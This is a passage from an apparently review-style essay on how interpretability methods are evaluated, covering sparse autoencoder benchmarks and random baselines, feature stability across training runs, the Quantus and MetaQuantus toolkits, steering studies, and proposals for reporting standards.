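Even under the strictest limit, learning raised explained variance from 0.430 to 0.691 and the causal editing score from 0.562 to 0.681. The soft-frozen decoder's high editing score is therefore poor evidence that random directions are enough. However, good reconstruction evidently requires only small changes in ordinary training too. In one normal run, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of the training steps, when most directions had barely moved, compared with 0.86 at the end.

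The limit barely changed probing scores, because probing uses only the features' activity and ignores their directions. Chanin showed this by shuffling the decoder, so that each feature received another feature's direction. Sparse probing stayed at about 0.86 and automated interpretability at 0.79, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. So the frozen encoder is the more informative baseline for interpretability and probing. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on interpretability, while the average score with full training was 0.90.

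When Chanin also replaced both the encoder and the decoder with random weights, keeping the usual number of active features, all six metrics he tested fell. Automated interpretability dropped from 0.79 to 0.69, slightly below the 0.71 that a judge would get in SAEBench by always answering "not active". The scores can therefore show that an autoencoder has learned nothing, but some of them don't show the loss of half its weights.

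### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each representation was the sum of about 20 of them. They gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and number of active features. They counted a feature as found if its similarity to a learned direction was above 0.8.

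In the more realistic version, the most common features were about 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka found only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

The frequencies explain part of this. They were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 8% of features accounted for about 55% of all feature activity. An autoencoder can reconstruct the data fairly well from those features alone. But BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka also failed when all the features were equally common. They explained about 67% of the variance, yet BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK found 99.9% of them, so it was possible to recover the features.

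This doesn't show that TopK is the best design for real models. On Gemma, frozen versions of TopK came about as close to full training as frozen versions of the other designs. Synthetic tests also give conflicting results about which design is best. When Korznikov and colleagues ran SynthSAEBench, TopK's directions were closest to the true ones and Matryoshka's were furthest, whereas the SynthSAEBench paper had found Matryoshka to be the best. The two studies used different training settings and calculated the match differently.

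### Autoencoders for untrained language models

Another approach is to randomise the language model instead of the autoencoder. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. It then used the fuzzing test to score descriptions of the features.

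In many settings, the features of the random models scored about as high as those of the trained models. The gap was wider for the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, which destroyed any consistent link between words and the model's representations. The control scored close to chance.

A random network still processes the same word in a similar way each time, so it can produce features that are easy to describe. One feature in an untrained Pythia model activated on the word "trainers", whether it meant people or shoes. A feature in another random copy activated on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving" and "Tony Stark". By contrast, a feature in the trained model activated on phrases about economic development.

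Heap and colleagues illustrate one possible mechanism with a simple model. Suppose a representation x is a sum of a few active features, so x = Dz, where the columns of D are the features' directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

A random layer of this kind changes the directions but keeps the same few entries of z active, so it preserves the sparse structure of its input, and a sparse autoencoder can find that structure. Real language models also have nonlinear parts, which sometimes made the data look even sparser in small simulations. Heap and colleagues leave open which of the two effects matters more.

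They did find a measure that separated trained models from random ones. For each feature, they calculated the entropy of its activity across tokens. A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8 ≈ 2.08. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way.

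High entropy alone isn't a sign of a good feature, since the control with scrambled words also had high entropy. The trained models differed in that some of their features were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. The average interpretability score doesn't show this difference because a feature for one word can score as high as a feature for a broad theme. Heap and colleagues state that they are not claiming autoencoders learn nothing more from trained models.

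### Chanin's five requirements

Chanin's audit tested six SAEBench metrics: automated interpretability, RAVEL, sparse probing, its larger version sae-probes, and the two tests that remove concepts from a classifier, SCR and TPP. He proposes that a good metric should

1. rise with the autoencoder's true quality, where this is known
2. rise as training continues
3. give nearly the same score when someone repeats it on the same autoencoder
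4. separate different autoencoders by much more than its own random variation
5. rank autoencoders in the same order when someone changes a setting that shouldn't matter.

To test repeatability, Chanin scored one widely used autoencoder five times with different random seeds. The seed affects, for example, which features are sampled for the automated test.

The standard deviation s of the five scores determines how large a difference between two autoencoders has to be before it is unlikely to be noise. If each score has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2 σ. If σ were known exactly, the usual 95% threshold would be 1.96 × √2 σ, or 2.77σ. Five runs give only a rough estimate of σ, so Chanin replaces 1.96 with 2.78, the corresponding value from a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

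smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

For the automated interpretability score, s is 0.004, so the smallest reliable difference is 3.93 × 0.004 = 0.016. If two autoencoders score 0.84 and 0.85 in one run each, the difference is too small to show which is better.

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 feature | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
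| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 features removed | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself. For sparse probing, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the 0.03 gap between Korznikov and colleagues' best baseline and full training, although they averaged three runs, which reduces the noise.

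These thresholds cover only the noise from scoring. Someone comparing two training methods also has to allow for differences between training runs.

### Scores that fall during training

Chanin next trained four autoencoders for 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them 28 times, starting before training. Two used BatchTopK and two used Matryoshka, with 50 or 100 active features. Automated interpretability, sparse probing, sae-probes and the main RAVEL score all rose. TPP and SCR fell for all four autoencoders when the test removed 50 or more features. With the usual setting of 10 features, SCR also fell for both BatchTopK autoencoders.

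A score that falls during training may be accurate, because training can make some property of an autoencoder worse, for example by splitting a broad feature into narrow ones. Chanin's case against SCR and TPP is stronger because both metrics also did badly when he knew the true features.

For that test, he trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench's artificial data. He measured their true quality by pairing each learned direction with a different true one and averaging the pairs' similarities. Each autoencoder had room for only 4,096 of the 16,384 true features, so he created separate tasks for the common features it should learn and the rarer ones it should miss. The table shows rank correlations between each metric and true quality on tasks about the common features.

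| Metric | Smallest setting | Middle setting | Largest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 or 16 features) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 features) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500 features) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

At its usual setting of 10 features, TPP scores were unrelated to autoencoder quality on these tasks. They had a correlation of 0.42 with quality on the tasks about features the autoencoders should have missed, where there should have been none. SCR looked reasonable with 10 features, but with 500, worse autoencoders tended to score higher. Even with 10, a perfect autoencoder built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

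One possible reason is that SCR and TPP remove a fixed number of features. If an autoencoder stores gender in one feature, removing the ten features most related to gender also removes nine that contain other information. An autoencoder that spreads gender over ten features would lose less other information. Chanin recommends against using either metric. The earlier SAEBench finding that larger dictionaries have worse SCR scores is therefore less certain.

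Sparse probing did best in the synthetic test but was poor at distinguishing good autoencoders from one another. With 16 features, nearly all of them scored above 0.99 accuracy on single-feature tasks, though their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin couldn't test automated interpretability or RAVEL this way because artificial features have no meaning to describe.

### Ranking similar autoencoders

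Researchers usually compare small changes to one design, so Chanin trained four variants of Matryoshka that differed in one setting. He trained each variant from three random seeds and scored it at several checkpoints during training. He then measured how much of the variation in each metric came from differences between variants, differences between seeds and changes from one checkpoint to the next.

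The variant accounted for 16% of the variation in automated interpretability scores, the seed for 11% and the checkpoint for 72%. For SCR with 10 features, the variant accounted for only 9%. In simulations with pure noise, the variant's share exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Only 7 of 34 scores had a variant share above 20%. Four of these measured basic properties such as reconstruction, and the other three were the main RAVEL score and sae-probes with one or five features.

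For nine of the 34 scores, the best-scoring variant was different for each seed. This is only weak evidence against the scores, because if the winner were chosen at random from the four variants, this would happen for about 13 of the 34 (37.5%). The four variants may also be equally interpretable, in which case a good metric shouldn't rank one above another. Reconstruction error ranked them in the same order for every seed, but that doesn't mean people would understand one better than another.

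The metrics agreed more when the autoencoders were very different from each other. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 for the mixture of BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders, and only 0.08 for the four similar ones. Across all the tests, sae-probes was the most reliable metric of feature quality. Chanin attributes this to its many datasets and the way it tunes its probes.

### Do two training runs find the same features?

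If a language model has one correct set of features, autoencoders trained on it should find roughly the same ones each time. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using autoencoders trained on the same data in the same order that differed only in their random starting weights.

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the researchers paired the features of the two dictionaries one-to-one, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average similarity. They did this once for the encoder and once for the decoder. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

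Two autoencoders for Pythia-160M, each with about 32,000 features, shared 42% of them. Two for Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an autoencoder's features still appeared in none of the others. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training.

Features found in more runs had higher interpretability scores on average, but some with no match in a second run were also interpretable. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its closest match in the second run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside words. A single run therefore misses features that people could understand. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a representation rather than a complete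 list of what the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more favourable account. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and checked how often each feature of one run reappeared in the other 95. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of them. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because they used a different language model and dictionary size and compared only the decoder's directions.

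Stable features also mattered more for reconstruction and for GPT-2's predictions. Unstable features were active less often, so the researchers switched off four of them for every stable one, but switching off the stable features still did much more damage. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features but only 11% of the descriptions of stable ones. Descriptions of stable features were more often about phrases and broader meanings.

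Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable features reflect a choice of axes rather than noise. They tested this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in one plane. The 80 reappeared in almost every run, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The autoencoders found the plane but chose different directions within it, just as many pairs of rotated axes could describe the ball's position and brightness.

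The real unstable features were also concentrated in a region that was similar from run to run. But that region had far more dimensions than a plane. Its effective number of dimensions was about 60% of GPT-2's total, compared with 80% for stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation may not apply to every unstable feature. Where it does apply, the label on a single unstable feature describes one of many possible axes.

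Agreement between runs distinguished a trained model from one with random weights, which automated interpretability had failed to do. When the researchers trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of features that were stable across runs fell sharply, while interpretability scores could remain high.

Stability has its own weaknesses as a score. Older ReLU autoencoders were 81% stable but explained less of the variance than TopK ones with a similar number of active features (0.83 compared with 0.89). Autoencoders can also agree by accident if they start from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a widely used collection, shared a seed, which may explain why another group had found matching features in neighbouring layers.

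### Weak metrics or weak autoencoders?

The stability results suggest that autoencoders learn more than the small gaps might imply, at least for GPT-2. Suppose two soft-frozen autoencoders start from unrelated random directions and each moves a feature as far as allowed toward the same true direction. Each learned direction then has a similarity of about 0.6 to the true one, so their similarity to each other is typically only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well below the 0.7 needed to count as a match. Soft-frozen autoencoders should therefore have almost no stable features, whereas about half the features in GPT-2's autoencoders were stable after full training. Full training finds recurring directions that the soft-frozen version can't reach, but the scores for interpretability and causal editing barely reflect the difference.

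Korznikov and colleagues' results give mixed support to another possibility, that random directions are partly meaningful when they resemble real data. Drawing a frozen decoder's directions to match the spread of Gemma's representations raised explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57. But doing the same for a frozen encoder lowered it from 0.48 to 0.11, and lowered probing accuracy from 0.64 to 0.61. Random directions can also look meaningful because the texts that lie farthest along any direction tend to resemble one another, as the earlier work on BERT found, so even a random feature may have a describable theme.

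Weak metrics seem to explain most of the small gaps. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of current evaluation rather than of sparse autoencoders. They also discuss the objection that features may be meaningful only in groups. If so, probing with five features should have favoured full training, but the best baseline was only 3% to 8% behind. However, the regions that Gerasimov and colleagues found contain many more than five features. A fairer test would compare whole regions between trained and frozen autoencoders, then check whether people can predict what activates them.

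## Should there be one standard, and what would it contain?

Two metrics for the same property can give opposite results. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) drew heat maps for a digit classifier with three methods, then ranked the methods with two common faithfulness metrics. One metric ranked the plain gradient first and the other ranked it last. An author who favoured the gradient could report only the first metric.

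### The case for a shared benchmark

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Quantus*, complain that researchers keep inventing new tests for explanations and running them with different settings and preprocessing, which makes the results hard to compare and sometimes contradictory. They fear that one-sided evaluations will damage the field's credibility. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanations for attention-based models that combine several kinds of input, calls this variety a "significant barrier to the standardization of evaluation metrics". In a neighbouring field, *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reviewed 105 studies of technical systems that explain their own behaviour and found no standard way to evaluate them.

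SAEBench shows that a shared benchmark is possible, but it also spread the use of two scores, SCR and TPP, that Chanin later advised against. A benchmark makes results comparable even when it measures the wrong thing, so researchers should test a metric before they agree on it.

### The case against a single number

Zachary Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) that people use "interpretability" for several distinct ideas. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended that a paper's evaluation match its claim. Even the developers of Quantus, who want more standardisation, write that there is "no one-size-fits-all metric for all tasks".

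Averaging an encoder's scores can hide differences that matter to its users. Suppose encoder A scores 0.9 for the faithfulness of its heat maps and 0.3 for how well people can predict its units' activity, while encoder B scores 0.6 on both. Both average 0.6, but A is better for an engineer who uses heat maps to look for Clever Hans effects, and B is better for a biologist who wants to name the units.

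A single number also gives developers a target. For example, some metrics measure how much of a heat map falls on the labelled object. If that were the standard, a program that found the object and highlighted it would get a perfect score without examining the model.

These are good reasons not to combine the scores, but they don't justify letting each author choose which ones to report. If every paper reported the same set of scores separately, readers could compare papers without treating the scores as measures of the same thing. This still wouldn't show whether any of the scores matter in practice.

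### Judging interpretability by its usefulness

Some researchers prefer to judge an interpretability method by whether it helps with a task, such as finding a model's mistakes or changing the text it generates. Tasks often have a ground truth, which explanations rarely do, and researchers can compare the method with simpler ones on the same task.

Sparse autoencoders have often done badly in such comparisons. Korznikov and colleagues cite two examples from 2025. One introduced AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, and reported in its title that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". The other, by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, led that team to make sparse autoencoders a lower research priority.

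Lao considers a similar view about learning methods in general, that performance should be the main criterion. He replies that strong results may not carry over to new data if nobody knows which assumptions they depend on. For example, the overall accuracy of the chest X-ray classifier built on PubMedCLIP hid many false alarms in one of its two data sources. Success at a task also doesn't show that anyone understands the features, as the RAVEL test illustrates.

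This distinction matters partly because the most understandable features are not necessarily the most useful ones. The most direct evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who found a rank correlation of 0.30 between automated interpretability scores and steering performance. Their 90 autoencoders covered three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity, all with dictionaries of about 16,000 features. They tested 100 features from each autoencoder on ten instructions, using five to choose how strongly to steer and the other five to measure the result.

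A language model rated each steered text from 0 to 2 on concept (C), instruction (I) and fluency (F), and the steering score is the harmonic mean of the three:

steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero. The average scores for the three language models were only 0.13 to 0.17. Since the lowest possible score above zero is 1, at most about 17% of the steered texts scored above zero. The study therefore mostly compares autoencoders that steer badly.

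The 95% confidence interval for the overall correlation was 0.16 to 0.42, so there is probably a relation. But the correlation depended on how many features were active per token, as the table shows. Each row covers 15 autoencoders.

| Active features | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 520 | −0.22 | 0.28 |
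| 820 | −0.05 | 0.85 |

The average of these six correlations was 0.17, with an interval of −0.03 to 0.36. Among autoencoders with the same number of active features, the interpretability score may therefore be a weak predictor of steering unless that number is small. Part of the relation may also come from the descriptions, because a judge given a wrong description will predict the feature's activity badly and will probably also fail to find the described concept in the steered text.

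Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, which raised the average steering scores to between 0.29 and 0.40. They report that the link between interpretability and steering scores then disappeared, and conclude that interpretability is "at best irrelevant" for the best steering features.

The result doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because the correlation that vanished (−0.07) was between interpretability and the percentage improvement in steering, not the final steering score. Suppose selection raises one autoencoder's score from 0.10 to 0.30 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40. The first improves by 200% and the second by 100%, but the second still steers better. Interpretable autoencoders could therefore still steer better after selection, even if they improve less.

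Steering also doesn't require anyone to understand the feature. Comprehensibility should matter more when someone searches a model for irrelevant cues, because they have to recognise that a feature responds to, say, printed captions. A fair test of usefulness would include tasks like this.

### Quantus

Quantus is a Python toolkit with more than 30 metrics, mainly for heat maps of image classifiers. It sorts them into six groups.

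| Group | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Whether changing important inputs changes the output more |
| Robustness | Whether the heat map stays stable when the image changes slightly |
| Localisation | Whether the heat map highlights a chosen region, such as an object |
| Complexity | Whether the heat map highlights only a few inputs |
| Randomisation | Whether the heat map changes when the model's weights or the labels become random |
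| Axiomatic | Whether the heat map has certain mathematical properties |

Only the first group directly measures faithfulness. Complexity is a proxy for comprehensibility, since a short explanation can still be confusing. None of the groups involves people. Hedström and colleagues warn that results can be highly sensitive to a metric's settings. The toolkit lets users check this, for instance by changing what replaces hidden pixels and seeing how the ranking of methods changes.

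The Quantus toolkit doesn't directly cover models without labels. According to its documentation, users of its deletion-type test, Pixel-Flipping, must supply the output labels to explain, and its general class for metrics takes the same input. An encoder has no such labels. A researcher could use Crabbé and van der Schaar's inner product to turn the encoder's output into one number, and treat that number as the only class. But the weights in the inner product depend on the image, so each image would need its own version of the model. Pixel-Flipping also applies a softmax to the outputs by default. With only one output, a softmax always gives 1, so hiding pixels would appear to have no effect until the user turned the softmax off.

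### Testing the metrics

MetaQuantus, a companion tool, tests the metrics themselves. Hedström and colleagues argue that without correct explanations, nobody can establish whether a metric is valid, meaning that it measures what it should. But one can still check whether it is reliable. They add noise to the image or to the network's weights at two strengths. Slight noise leaves the predicted class unchanged, so a metric's scores should stay about the same. Strong noise changes the predicted class, so the scores should get worse. They then average four numbers between 0 and 1:

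- how similar the scores are after slight noise, measured by the average p-value of a statistical test for a difference
- how different they are after strong noise, measured as 1 minus the average p-value
- how often explanation methods keep their rank after slight noise
- how often the score is worse after strong noise.

In one of the tests on ImageNet, Pixel-Flipping got 0.52, 1.00, 0.72 and 0.86, for an overall score of 0.77.

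No metric had an overall score close to 1, but the way the first number is calculated makes such a score nearly impossible. If slight noise only moves a metric's scores up and down at random, the p-values will be spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. An excellent metric would therefore get about 0.5 for the first number and at most about 0.88 overall. On ImageNet, 15 of the 20 results for the first number were between 0.45 and 0.60.

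The rankings are more informative. Faithfulness Correlation checks whether hiding pixels with higher total importance changes the output more. After slight noise, explanation methods kept their rank on this metric in only 33% to 34% of cases, about what randomly ranking the three methods would give. The metric is therefore weak evidence that one heat map is more faithful than another, at least in this setting.

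By contrast, a complexity metric that measures how evenly a heat map spreads its importance kept the ranking in every case. But it would be just as stable for heat maps that had nothing to do with the model. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that reliability doesn't imply validity and advise against relying on only one group of metrics. They also found that localisation metrics often failed to react to strong noise, and suspect this is because almost any heat map scores well when an object fills much of the image.

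MetaQuantus would need a new definition of slight noise to work on encoders, because the current one depends on the predicted class. Hedström and colleagues leave models with numerical outputs to future work. Noise could be defined as slight if it changes the representation less than cropping the photograph does. However, contrastive training makes an encoder's representations less sensitive to cropping, so this threshold would be stricter for those encoders than for others.

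### Baselines for sparse autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues propose a minimal protocol for anyone who uses standard scores to argue that a new kind of sparse autoencoder has learned meaningful features:

1. Train the three partly frozen baselines on the same data and with the same settings as the new autoencoder. Draw the frozen decoder's directions to match the spread of the real representations, and start the other two baselines from evenly spread directions.
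2. Score all four versions on every metric that the paper uses for its argument.
3. Repeat with several random seeds where possible.
4. Read the gaps separately for each metric, rather than giving one verdict of pass or fail.

The compute required is moderate. Each of their own training runs took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, so training four versions with three seeds each would take about 144 hours.

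The fourth step matters because a metric can support a claim only if it separates full training from the baselines. Suppose a new autoencoder scores 0.88 on automated interpretability and 0.80 on matching labelled attributes, while its best baseline scores 0.86 and 0.60. If the gaps are similar for every seed, the attribute scores are good evidence that training found features related to the attributes. The interpretability scores show only that the features are easy to describe, which is almost as true of the baseline's features.

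The protocol works for any representation, but Korznikov and colleagues measured the gaps only for language models. Researchers who apply it to image encoders will have no published figures for comparison. They should also include an untrained copy of the encoder, because the three baselines test only whether the autoencoder, not the encoder, has learned something.

### Disclosing human choices

Lao's proposal concerns what authors mean by "unsupervised". He asks papers to state six things:

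- which pretrained models the method uses
- whether it keeps them frozen or trains them further
- what data those models learned from
- how people collected and filtered the images
- which changes to an image the training treats as unimportant
- whether anyone tuned the pretraining on the evaluation data.

He checked 287 papers with "unsupervised" in their titles, published at the computer vision conference CVPR from 2020 to 2025. A growing share relied on models that others had already trained, many of them from a few families such as DINO and CLIP. If a new method built on DINO finds clean object outlines, that may be due to DINO or the photographs it was trained on rather than the new method.

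One objection is that every learning system involves human choices, so the distinction between supervised and unsupervised learning is mostly a matter of terminology. Lao agrees that the choices are unavoidable but thinks this is a reason to state them, in a short reporting item that doesn't make publication harder. This seems worth the small effort, though the list wouldn't show how much each choice affected the model. Lao suggests that tools for measuring these effects could eventually supplement it.

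The checklist can help readers interpret a unit, although it wasn't designed for interpretability. Lao notes that web searches for "cup" often return cups with the handle on the right. Suppose researchers claim that a unit responds to cups, and disclose that they never used mirrored images in training. A reader could reasonably suspect that the unit responds only to cups with the handle on the right, and could test this by mirroring the photographs.

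### What a paper on a new encoder could report

If a laboratory trains an image encoder on unlabelled photographs from the web and its paper makes several claims about interpretability, each claim needs its own evidence.

| What the paper reports | Claim it would support |
|---|---|
| Lao's six items | The encoder learned without labels, given the stated human choices |
| Masking tests of the heat maps with several baselines, plus the effect of slight noise on the ranking | The heat maps show which pixels affect the representation |
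| The same scores for an untrained copy of the encoder | The results come from training |
| Korznikov and colleagues' protocol for the sparse autoencoder, with a gap for each metric | Full training of the autoencoder finds more than partly random features do |
| A forced-choice test with people, using ordinary as well as extreme photographs and a control group without explanations | People can predict what activates the units |
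| Success at finding a known irrelevant cue, compared with a simpler method | The features help with this task |

None of the four proposals requires a test with people, so a paper could follow all of them and still have no direct evidence of comprehensibility. The forced-choice test would provide that evidence. If participants were right 85% of the time with explanations and 60% without, the gain of 25 percentage points would support the claim that people understand something about the sampled units, but not that they understand the encoder as a whole.

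Some of the items also affect how to interpret the others. For example, Lao's sixth item would show whether the laboratory chose its training settings by checking accuracy on ImageNet's labels. If the laboratory did, a close match between the encoder's clusters and ImageNet's categories would be weaker evidence that the encoder found those categories on its own.
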